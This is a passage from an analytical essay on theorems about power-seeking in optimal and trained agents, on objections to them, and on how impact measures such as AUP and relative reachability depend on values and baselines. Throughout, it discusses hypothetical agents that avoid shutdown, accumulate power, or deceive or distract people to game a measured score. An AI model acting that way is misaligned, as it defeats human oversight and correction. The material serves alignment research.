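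Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited time. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run behaviours open to the agent, such as staying in one particular room for ever. The theorem has two conditions:

- Swapping some pairs of states turns D′ into a part of D, so that D contains a copy of D′.
- The behaviours in D and D′ share no states with any other long-run behaviour that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

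Then, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour D as favour D′. An arrangement favours D if one of the best behaviours is in D and none is in D′.

The proof pairs each arrangement that favours D′ with one that favours D. Swapping the rewards along with the states gives the copy inside D the high rewards, so the new arrangement favours D. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour D as favour D′. The condition about shared states ensures that the swap doesn't change the value of anything else.

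The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that always knows which state it is in and follows an exactly optimal policy. Turner and colleagues prove related results for any discount factor, but these require symmetries that are harder to find. They also note that irregular randomness in an environment can make it hard for one set of behaviours to contain an exact copy of another.

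The main application of the theorems is to shutdown. An agent that has been switched off has only one long-run behaviour, staying off, while an agent that keeps running usually has many. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Optimal policies for most rearranged rewards therefore avoid the ghost, even though most of these rewards look nothing like the game's own score.

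They also consider a robot crossing a room with a vase, and conclude that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the robot's options. Yet the robot in the opening example breaks the vase, because its reward ignores it. Randomly rearranging that reward would spread the 100 points over particular combinations of robot position and vase condition, so breaking the vase would often put some of the points out of reach. People often write goals that ignore most of the world, but random rearrangement rarely produces such goals. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to ordinary side effects, even if it is right about shutdown.

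Seeking power is not always optimal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal twice as often, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B with multiplicity n if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, with no rearrangement counted twice. Then in every orbit, meaning all the rearrangements of one setting, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

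In a simplified Pac-Man, the only possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign them 10, 5 and 0 points, and a maximiser chooses death in two of these and fruit in four. The maximiser is retargetable, as are a procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random and one that always picks the worst, but a procedure that heads for the ghost regardless of its setting is not.

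Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms are usually more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which rewards are rare. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so changing the rewards outside that room can't lead it there. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for such games, can probably be directed to many outcomes by changing the rewards. From this they speculate that tendencies towards larger sets of outcomes appear as agents become more capable.

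Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens when training has shaped the agent's goal. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

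Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down. Let n be the number of states the agent can reach and return to often enough for its discounted number of visits to exceed one. If shutdown is optimal, it must have a higher reward than each of these n states, because the agent would collect the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and any one of these states makes it optimal to keep running. The agent never visited any of these states in training, so the swap doesn't affect its training behaviour. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

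The proof requires non-negative rewards, a high discount factor, an agent that learns a goal, and a goal drawn uniformly from the compatible set. It also assumes that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The proof depends heavily on this last assumption, which means that training has fixed none of the rewards at stake. The result then follows from counting how many compatible goals favour each option.

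### The landscape of attainable utilities

Turner also explained these ideas less formally in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a sequence of posts that covers what impact is, then power, then AUP. One post introduces the *attainable utility landscape*, the attainable utilities of all goals taken together. It describes a situation by what agents could achieve in it instead of by where things are. If the sea floods a forest, for example, the attainable utility of survival falls for the deer and rises for the fish. Turner proved that in a finite, deterministic environment, one can reconstruct the possible moves from the landscape and vice versa, so this description loses no information about the environment's structure.

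POWER is, apart from the adjustments in its formula, the average height of the landscape, while the AUP penalty measures how far the heights move, on average, when the agent acts instead of doing nothing. Turner defines the distance between two situations as the average absolute difference in attainable utility over all goals, and shows that AUP estimates this distance from a sample of auxiliary goals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the distance between them is at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the upper limit for irreversible changes is 100, so AUP penalises ordinary movement very little.

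The next step is not in the thesis's account of this distance, but it follows from the definitions. For any set of goals,

average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ≥ |average of Qᵢ(s, a) − average of Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is again the attainable utility of goal i after action a, and ∅ is doing nothing. The left side is the AUP penalty averaged over goals, before division by SCALE. The right side is the absolute change in average attainable utility. It can't be larger, because gains for some goals cancel losses for others on the right but not on the left.

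Suppose that action a leads to state x, doing nothing leads to state y, and every state has the same expected reward. The right side then equals

(γ²/(1 − γ)) · |POWER(x) − POWER(y)|.

In the example with the doors, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent that does nothing ends up in the left room. Entering the hallway instead gives it 0.25 more POWER, so the average penalty must be at least 8.1 × 0.25, or about 2.03. The actual average penalty is about 2.99.

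If the hallway is instead a single room that the agent can never leave, both doors lead to a POWER of 1/2, but the average penalty for going right is 3.00, because the two rooms suit different goals. A large AUP penalty can therefore occur with no change in the agent's power, although a small penalty rules out a large change in power. In a theory of how agents change the world, AUP would measure change in general, including gains in power.

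The inequality holds exactly only for the goals that the designers use. Turner's sampling bound implies that, with rewards between 0 and 1, 185 random goals are enough to estimate POWER to within 0.1 with at least 95% probability, however many states there are. The bound gives no guarantee at this precision for five goals, the number that sufficed in the gridworlds. The inequality also covers only the agent's own power, so it does not protect the people locked in by a robot that keeps the key.

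### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Another post in the sequence proposes the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*: optimal policies for goals that conflict with human interests tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power. If this is true, stopping an agent from gaining power removes its main reason to cause a catastrophe. The ideal form of AUP would therefore let an agent pursue its goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Turner thought there was a decent chance that no simple formula would achieve this.

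The theorems show, under their assumptions, that optimal policies for most rearranged rewards keep more options open, but not that anyone else loses power as a result. In the example with the doors, the agent gains power by entering the hallway and nobody is worse off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents. They only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

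The conjecture is also about goals that conflict with human interests, and these goals may not resemble random rearrangements. People usually try to specify good goals, and their mistakes may follow patterns that a count of rearrangements doesn't capture.

### Objections to the theorems

The most detailed criticism comes from the philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same means are useful for many different goals. Thorstad separates this from two stronger claims, that agents are likely to pursue those means and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

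He argues that the theorems support conclusions about avoiding shutdown but don't prove the strongest claim. An agent with a lot of formal power is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to help humanity or save the whales. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial reply. It accepts that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options, so convergence predicts little. But it argues that predictions become more reliable if agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This doesn't complete the argument for catastrophe, and the paper doesn't claim it does. The gap matters less for the 2019 proposal, since a theory of how optimisation changes an environment doesn't have to predict a catastrophe.

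Thorstad's next objection is more serious for such a theory. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states in which the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals lead the agent into it.

If we replace the left room in the door example with nine connected rooms for counting sheep, a patient agent goes left for 9/12, or 75%, of reward draws, up from 25%, although nothing important has changed. Accepting this result implies that we could easily steer dangerous agents into a harmless activity by adding more rooms for it. Rejecting it on the grounds that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting rooms alike means giving up counting states, which was the basis for predicting that agents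 avoid shutdown.

The best available reply is to make rewards depend on features instead of individual states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends only on which items the agent is carrying. Nine rooms with the same features then have the same reward and count as one. This removes the paradox, but somebody must choose the features, and the predictions depend on that choice.

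Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do from rearrangements of its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the bad rearrangements without making him any more likely to have had one of them. Similarly, an intelligent agent trained on reasonably good data may be far from having most of the values the theorem counts.

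Krakovna and Kramar partly answer Thorstad's objection. They rearrange rewards only in states that the agent never saw in training, so every goal they count is consistent with what the agent learned. But they also treat all these goals as equally likely, which Thorstad disputes. CoinRun gives each side some support. The agent learned an unintended goal, but it was a simple one closely related to the intended goal, not a random rearrangement of rewards.

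Thorstad's own evidence that capable systems learn better values is also weak. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused. A good answer in conversation is only slight evidence of what a system would do with real power. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how the goals of trained systems are distributed, which neither paper measures.

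Even if most reward functions favour keeping options open, it also doesn't follow that most trained agents will do so, because an agent's reward isn't necessarily its goal. Turner later warned against treating a reward as a goal, and he and Tadepalli concede in a footnote that they use the term loosely in this way themselves.

They reply that retargetability requires only that changing the reward in training changes what the trained agent does, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. The agent doesn't have to want reward. This reply is good but incomplete, and it fits the way developers use rewards. A theorem about rearrangements also requires that swapping two rewards reliably moves the agent from one set of outcomes to the other, which remains an assumption for large trained systems.

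### Pressure, or only its limit?

The original theorem is about optimal choice, the limit that increasing optimisation pressure approaches. The retargetability theorem also covers weaker agents, but its conclusion doesn't depend on pressure, since it applies even to an agent that picks outcomes at random.

Best-of-n sampling in the example with the doors shows the difference. A patient agent draws n random plans and carries out the one that leads to the best room. It could draw each plan by picking the left or right door with equal chance and then a room behind it, or by picking one of the four rooms directly with equal chance. The table shows how often the agent goes right, averaged over random rewards.

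| Plans drawn | Random plans pick a door first | Random plans pick a room directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If random plans pick a door first, pressure makes the agent more likely to choose the larger set of options. If they pick a room directly, the average doesn't change, because nothing distinguishes the four rooms before the rewards are known, but pressure still changes what the agent does for a given goal. With one plan, the agent has a 75% chance of going right whatever its goal. With many plans, it almost always goes right for three quarters of goals and almost never for the rest. The theorem for optimal agents covers only the limit of many plans, where both columns reach 0.75. To predict how the probability changes as pressure increases, one also needs to know what the agent does under no pressure.

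Turner and Tadepalli expect that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches optimal choice will show the same tendencies after a finite amount of computation. They haven't proved this, and even with a proof, we might not know how much computation is needed.

An appendix by Turner and colleagues offers a more promising idea for intermediate levels of pressure. They redefine POWER to use the policy an agent would actually find for each goal instead of the best possible one. In their example, going left gives the agent a choice of two final states that are easy to find. Going right gives it three, but two of these can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number.

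With evenly spread rewards, an agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions has a power of 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. An agent that knows the whole environment has 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Going right therefore gives the weaker agent less power than going left, and the stronger agent more. A theory of optimisation pressure would have to predict the level of ability at which going right starts to give more power. Such a theory could use this definition of power, but that level can't be derived from the theorems for optimal agents.

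## Does a measure of impact have to say what people value?

Thorstad's Dreamland example shows that predictions about power depend on how we count an agent's options. Measuring how much an agent has changed its environment raises a similar problem, because someone must first decide which differences to include and how much weight to give each. Researchers working on early impact measures hoped to settle this without knowing what people value.

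### The hope for a neutral scale

In 2018 Turner listed the properties he wanted in an impact measure. One was that it should be *value-agnostic*, meaning that an agent could compute it without complicated information about human goals. He wanted this mainly because designers need an impact measure most if their attempts to teach an AI human values fail, and a measure built on the same teaching would fail too. He also argued that a measure containing human values would be as hard to build as a fully aligned AI, since an agent could do good by minimising it.

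Turner also wanted the measure to give roughly the same answer however the agent describes the world. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from a website that explained alignment concepts, describes a similar hope for one measure of distance between outcomes that would work whether an AI describes the world in terms of quarks, atoms or chess moves. Researchers could then observe how the measure works in simple early systems and use it again in advanced ones.

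Turner no longer endorses this list, and he has pointed out that his second argument works only if the measure indicates which direction is good. A measure could include the fact that people care about the colour of a vase, but not which colour they prefer. No agent could learn from that measure how to do good, even though it contains some information about values. A measure can therefore depend on values without containing all of them.

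### Why a neutral measure may be useless

The best-known objection comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. In a March 2019 passage that appears in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, he writes that he thinks it is hard for an impact measure to have all three properties people want from it: objectivity (it does not depend on human values), safety (it prevents every catastrophe) and usefulness (the agent can still do its job).

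An impact penalty that is objective, safe and useful is harder to design than one with only two of those properties. If a task is worth at most 1 point, a penalty of 2 points for doing anything is objective and safe, but the agent never acts. A penalty of zero is objective and leaves the agent useful, but prevents nothing. A penalty based on what people consider catastrophic could be safe and useful, but it wouldn't be objective.

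Shah's example of the conflict is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Its physical effects on the day of the match might have been the same as in our world, so an objective measure would have to allow AlphaGo in both worlds or forbid it in both. Turner replied that people could recover from such a defeat by switching the program off, and that one event can rarely ruin real human goals permanently. Shah acknowledged that he hadn't proved his claim.

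*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a more ordinary example. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands at the edge. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. On the fastest route, the robot goes straight through the pool and kicks the bucket in. Can the robot undo this?

Armstrong imagines three owners of a bucket of water. The first has ordinary water and cares only about the amount, so the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. The second has balanced the salts for an industrial process, and restoring that balance takes a lot of difficult work. The third has kept the water from her late husband's last bath and cares about the exact molecules, which nobody can restore.

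Suppose the fast route is worth 5 extra points. A neutral measure has no information about the owner, so it gives the same impact d for kicking each bucket. The robot kicks all three buckets if β · d is below 5 and none if it is above 5, so no single β gives the right behaviour in every case. Avoiding the bucket every time is not a general solution, because a robot that avoided every act doing irreversible damage according to *some* goal would do nothing. Armstrong points out that almost any act does such damage.

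Some people who replied to Armstrong tried to separate the cases without using human values. Donald Hobson suggested looking at later consequences. If the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, kicking the bucket leads to a very different physical future, and one can detect this from the energy involved. Michael Cohen suggested counting goals. For most goals that need the salt mixture, the loss is about equal to the cost of making it again, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) should penalise losing an expensive mixture more than losing a cheap one.

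Both ideas could protect the industrial bucket, but probably not the widow's. Her grief involves very little energy, and hardly any goals in a random sample would require those particular molecules. Cohen's argument still matters for a theory of impact, because it implies that a neutral measure could often match people's judgments of large practical losses and fail mainly on things that few goals require.

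Krakovna agreed with Armstrong that a neutral measure can't distinguish the buckets, but she didn't think this was a serious problem. Designers can lower β when the task is urgent, for example if there is a fire on the other side of the pool, and they can give more weight to the states that people care about. She thought a measure could use some information about values, as long as it needed less than an AI would need to learn human values in general. Armstrong accepted this. He expected a measure to need only part of what people value, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

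Designers might not have to ask people what they value. Krakovna pointed to an algorithm called RLSP, which infers preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. For instance, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been taking care to walk round it. A bucket beside a pool is much weaker evidence of what people want.

By her 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, and she wasn't certain that adding human preferences to an impact measure would be easier than learning values in general. One possible advantage is that a reward with a separate part for low impact would be easier for people to interpret.

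### How finely to describe the world

Values also enter through the *state representation*, the description of the environment used to compute impact. Exact states almost never recur, so, as Armstrong says, we call a change reversible if we can get back to a state similar enough that we don't care about the difference.

Even the heat from a running computer can eventually alter who meets whom and which children are born. Daniel Filan concluded from this that an impact measure probably needs a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge how good a world is. If getting that description takes as much human input as learning values directly, one could learn the values instead and not measure impact. He called this more of an impression than a belief.

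Limiting what the agent can perceive would remove some irrelevant detail, such as differences in air molecules between two otherwise identical rooms. But people can't see some poisonous gases, and Krakovna wouldn't want a robot to miss those. She said on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that affects what people value. A description that treats everything as one state is too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish a green vase from a red one.

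Under this rule, two situations should share a description only if people value them equally. The description must also record differences that affect what can happen later, such as whether a vase is about to fall. Applying the rule perfectly would require knowing, for every pair of situations, whether people are indifferent between them. That is most of what there is to know about their values, apart from which situations they prefer, so in practice designers would need an approximation.

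Krakovna suggested defining impact over combinations of features the agent has already learned. A household robot trained to carry out people's tasks will probably have developed internal features for things like vases and their colours. She hadn't tried this and didn't know how practical it would be. The features would also depend on the tasks used in training. A robot that has only ever fetched and poured water is unlikely to learn a feature for whose bath the water came from.

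### One broken vase, any score

The effect of these choices is easy to calculate for the vase that nobody can repair. Suppose relative reachability gives "intact" a weight of w and "broken" a weight of 1 − w. The only loss is in the reachability of "intact", which falls by 1, so the score is

w · 1 + (1 − w) · 0 = w.

The same breakage can therefore score anything from 0 to 1. The earlier figure of 0.5 came from weighting both states equally, which is no more neutral than any other choice of w.

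Equal weights don't remove the choice, because the number of states depends on how finely the description divides each outcome. Whoever decides how finely to describe the fragments of a broken vase therefore sets w, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the description distinguishes nine positions of the intact vase but has only one state for a broken vase. With no discounting, breaking the vase makes nine of the ten states unreachable and scores 0.9. If the description has one state for the intact vase and nine arrangements of the fragments, and the agent can sweep the fragments from any arrangement into any other, breaking the vase scores 0.1.

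The weights can also change which of two acts has the larger impact. If keeping the vase intact has weight w and keeping a table unscratched has weight 1 − w, permanent damage to the vase scores w and permanent damage to the table scores 1 − w. Damaging the vase therefore has the larger impact only when w is above 0.5. Whatever the weights, one act scores at least as high as another if it reduces every option at least as much. If it reduces any option less, putting all the weight on that option gives the other act the higher score.

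### Turner's reply

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), Turner argues that impact is a change in agents' ability to get what they want. He says people got stuck because they asked how different the world is, when they should have asked why something feels like a big deal. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but make no difference to us. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who had no idea what matter is made of.

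This explains why the three buckets differ, but it makes impact depend more on values, since an agent's ability to get what it wants depends on what it wants. Turner argues separately for a neutral *formula*, because he expects AUP to register large gains in power under almost any set of auxiliary goals. When Armstrong raised the bucket example, Turner answered that AUP is meant to stop the agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. It isn't meant to work out what they would mind, and an agent that spares an ordinary bucket has done no harm.

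The bucket example is a much weaker objection if the aim is only to prevent catastrophes. But Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, argued in the thread on pessimism that this lower aim limits what the AI can be used for. If AUP is the only thing that makes an AI safe, people can't safely use the AI for ordinary purposes like inventing a better widget, because it may still cause harms short of a catastrophe. They would have to keep it for work important enough to justify those harms.

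Turner also denies that AUP depends on a description of the world's state. He says that in realistic settings its auxiliary goals would score the agent's observations. This avoids deciding what the world is made of, but somebody still has to choose the sensors. A robot with a camera but no chemical sensor gets the same observations from pool water and salt-balanced water, unless something visible goes wrong later.

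Measuring people's own attainable utility is no easier. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that people value things in their picture of the world, and some of those things don't exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If we measure how well this person expects to do, an AI can raise the score by deceiving them. If we measure how well they will really do, it isn't clear what number to give the ghosts' happiness. Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which an AI distracts a driver who is about to go over a cliff, because noticing the cliff would lower the driver's estimate of what they can achieve. Turner accepted that the formal definitions weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective.

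### Is impact a separate problem?

A measure that requires specifying only part of what people value might still be useful if it split alignment into two easier problems. Vaniver, another LessWrong contributor, doubts that it does, because splitting a problem helps only if one can solve the parts independently. He considers minimising impact a good habit, a little like walking along a pavement without startling the birds, and expects a solution to alignment to include something similar. But he doesn't think solving impact first would help solve the rest of alignment.

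The penalty formula supports him. Suppose a task has a true value of 10 points and causes 100 points of damage, which the designers have measured perfectly. If they mistakenly set the reward at 1,000, the agent still does the task, because 1,000 − 100 is above zero. A correct penalty protects people from a wrong reward only if the error is smaller than the penalty. Raising β covers larger errors, but it also makes the agent refuse more of the things people want.

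Vaniver did see a different benefit. Researchers usually try to teach an AI values by asking people which of two situations is better. They could instead ask how much, or in what way, the situations differ, and use the answers to teach the AI a description of the world. Armstrong's point about agreement suggests that these questions may be easier, since two people who disagree about whether a forest should become a town can probably agree that it would be a big change. Vaniver expected this approach to help with other alignment problems, but not to remove the main difficulty of getting values into a machine.

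### Checking that an optimiser favours no goal

Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, is sceptical of impact penalties. He argues that adding a penalty to the training objective does little good if the danger is that the trained model pursues some other objective. He would rather accept that there are many sets of values and use the same formulas to check whether an optimisation procedure serves some goals better than others.

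Suppose we give the procedure each goal i in turn, and it produces a policy πᵢ. Let Vᵢ(πᵢ) be the total discounted score that this policy is expected to earn on goal i, and let Vᵢ(∅) be the score from doing nothing. Hubinger's measure is the standard deviation over goals of

Vᵢ(πᵢ) − Vᵢ(∅).

A standard deviation of zero means the procedure helps every goal equally. AUP instead averages the absolute changes, so it can't detect favouritism. If one procedure adds 4 points to each of two goals, while another adds 7 to the first and 1 to the second, the average change is 4 in both cases. The standard deviation is 0 for the first procedure and 3 for the second.

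Hubinger is concerned about values that are hard to specify. If AI is much better at raising profits than at improving people's lives, the people who want profits will gain an advantage even if every AI faithfully does what its user asks. If an AI's procedure is neutral, its designers can also concentrate on checking the goal they have given it.

We can apply this test without knowing which goals are right, but we need a list of goals and a common unit for them. One commenter mentioned goals that no optimiser can advance, such as making perpetual motion machines. If we add that goal to the two that the procedure advanced by 4 points each, the changes are 4, 4 and 0, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 1.9. Measuring one of the original two goals in units a tenth as large would turn 4 and 4 into 4 and 40. Hubinger assumes comparable units and hopes that later work won't need a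 list of every value people care about.

### Does a theory need values too?

Armstrong's argument is strongest against a penalty, because the robot must compare a single number with its reward. An observer who only describes the robot's effects doesn't need a single number. They can report that the amount of water is the same, the salts are different and the original molecules are gone, and let the three owners decide how much each change matters.

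A theory built this way would still be selective, because nobody can predict every molecule. It would have to list the features or goals it covers, and it would be relative to that list. This is acceptable if the theory's laws hold for every reasonable list or specify how the result varies between lists. The theory would be much less useful if every new list required a new theory.

Philosophers of science are debating a similar question about measures of value-laden concepts in general. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) sees a growing consensus that such measures can succeed if their value-laden choices match the values of the people concerned. He thinks defenders of this view have failed to argue for its basic premise. For impact, the corresponding worry is that a list of goals could match people's values perfectly and still produce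 a quantity that follows no simple law.

Extending the earlier room example shows how a law can depend on weights. Suppose an agent draws n plans and carries out the one with the highest reward. The top tenth of plans by reward take a short route and break the vase, and the rest take a longer route and scratch the table. As before, the vase has weight w and the table 1 − w. The agent breaks the vase with probability p = 1 − 0.9ⁿ and otherwise scratches the table, so the expected impact is w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p).

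| Plans drawn | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

As the pressure increases, impact rises for someone who cares more about the vase and falls for someone who cares more about the table. At equal weights it doesn't change, although the agent's behaviour changes almost completely. Impact in this room still follows a law, which is that it rises with pressure exactly when w is above 0.5. The theory can leave out that condition if everyone agrees that the vase matters more, but otherwise it has to include w.

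Some results hold for any choice of weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts where each omitted attribute ends up under unlimited pressure, so it requires a list of attributes but no weights. The limit on how far expected impact can move for a given divergence from a reference policy also holds for any weights. If the weights add up to 1 and no single loss is larger than 1, the score always lies between 0 and 1, and the limit for the best of ten plans is 0.84. In the table, impact moves by at most 0.22 between one plan and ten. The limit applies whatever people value because it is loose and rules out very little.

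## What would have happened without the agent?

People can agree on how much a broken vase matters and still disagree about whether a robot broke it. Some changes in a room have other causes, such as people walking through, doors blowing open and things wearing out. To work out the robot's share, we have to compare the room with how it would have been without the robot. Naiff and Goel point out that this comparison involves *counterfactual* reasoning (about events that never took place) when the act is in the past, and causal reasoning when the agent is still considering it. In a gridworld, we can answer both kinds of question by running the simulator twice, but we can't rerun the real world.

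### When there is no "do nothing" button

Gridworlds usually include an action that leaves the agent where it is, but Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is "not so well defined" in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues took the baseline policy as given and left how to choose one to later work.

For a self-driving car about to enter a curve, "doing nothing" could mean cutting the motor, holding the wheel at its last angle, handing control to the passenger, or never having installed the system, in which case a person would be driving. A safe trip home has almost no impact compared with a trip under a human driver, but a large impact compared with holding the wheel still, which ends in a crash. For an agent that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest treating an empty string as doing nothing. An empty reply may be harmless if someone has asked for a joke, but not if they have asked how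 to stop heavy bleeding.

The stepwise baseline suffers most from this problem because it always starts from the previous moment, when the car is already moving. Lindner and colleagues note that starting the baseline from the beginning of the task doesn't always help, since the agent may have taken over from a human driver on a highway. They argue that a baseline should be a safe policy. Experts could design one for each task, but this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

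A commenter on Krakovna's LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020, posted as Vika) asked whether an impact measure should judge the baseline, since what happens by default is sometimes terrible. Krakovna replied that the baseline is only meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. If an agent is never deployed and someone dies in the meantime, that death is not part of the agent's impact.

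Krakovna's view of the baseline seems right for working out what an agent caused. If a cleaning robot's baseline were a policy that also catches people when they fall, a robot that only cleaned would appear to have caused every fall. But Lindner and colleagues are right to worry about penalties, because a car penalised for departing from a baseline in which it crashes has a reason to crash. A default that is good enough for describing an agent's effects can therefore be dangerous when used in its reward.

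### The open door and the power plant

Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which an agent must leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline, even with simulated futures to catch delayed harm, doesn't give the agent a reason to close the door. When the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts the broken vase and the agent receives a penalty, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty.

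Suppose we count only the two states of the vase, with no discounting. Relative reachability gives the agent a penalty of 0.5 for opening the door. Closing it again adds no penalty but takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open. If the measure also counts gains, closing the door adds another 0.5, because this saves a vase that would have broken by default. With an inaction baseline that starts in the house, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.5 at every step after the vase broke, and none if it closed the door in time.

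Vika's post has a version with a car on a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it will keep moving and hit a pedestrian at a red light if the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to brake.

Filan had earlier proposed a test case in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, and people want the agent to clean it up. Krakovna told him that her door example was equivalent. She had once concluded that the stepwise baseline was clearly the best, but these delayed effects led her to abandon it for something closer to the inaction baseline.

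This brings back the problem of the agent that rescues a vase and then returns it to the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish good offsetting from bad by asking whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should close a door it opened only to get to the store, but it shouldn't put the vase back on the belt, because keeping the vase intact is the purpose of the rescue. They would build this distinction into the task reward, which the agent would receive in every state where the task remains done.

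Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it accept new side effects. Many tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown.

Krakovna also considered restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. This works for the conveyor belt, because the rescued vase becomes part of the new default. It also works for the door, because the agent earns nothing until it reaches the store, so it has to deal with the door first. But it could fail for the power plant. If the reward arrives when the plant starts running, pollution becomes part of the new default and the agent loses its reason to clean up.

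Lindner and colleagues propose a causal rule for tasks with a definite goal state. Designers would draw a graph of what causes what, forbid the agent to interfere with the consequences of reaching the goal, and let it undo its other effects. An agent that opens a door on its way to the store may close it, because arriving at the store doesn't cause the door to be open. If the goal is "the plant is running", pollution is a consequence of the goal, so the agent must leave it alone. If the goal is "homes have electricity", pollution is a consequence of how the agent reached the goal, so the agent may clean it up. Designers therefore have to solve part of the problem themselves when they word the goal.

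### An agent that never stops

The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant the longer an agent runs. On AXRP, Krakovna said that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted becomes more and more different from the real one. Suppose a robot built a bridge ten years ago and a town has since grown up on the far bank. The baseline still has no bridge and no town, so the robot can reduce its penalty by removing both. Naiff and Goel warn of this kind of harm, since other people may have made decisions that rely on the agent's earlier changes.

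They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares its plan with doing nothing over the same period. It then has a reason to close the door behind it, but not to undo what it did years ago. The comparison leaves out harm that appears after the period ends.

The penalty also depends on how long the agent has been running. Two identical situations can have different penalties because the do-nothing world has had longer to change in one of them. This makes training harder, because standard methods work best when the reward depends only on the present state. In the discussion of her post, Krakovna suggested comparing the agent's situation with one randomly chosen moment from the do-nothing run, or simulating the agent's policy and inaction for a random number of steps and comparing the results. These methods make the penalty easier to use in training,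 but they don't make an old baseline more relevant. Restarting the baseline after each completed subtask would make it more relevant, although Krakovna called that ad hoc.

An observer also has to choose the period over which to measure impact. The robot's impact after a week might be a few metres of steel over a river, and after ten years it might be a town. To compare two agents, we would have to measure both over the same period, and their ranking could still change if we chose a longer one.

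### A person who eats the sushi one time in ten

When chance plays a part, things could have gone many ways without the agent. In Krakovna's example on AXRP, a person has a 10% chance of coming in and eating the sushi. The agent shouldn't take the dish away if the person was going to come, or destroy it if nobody was.

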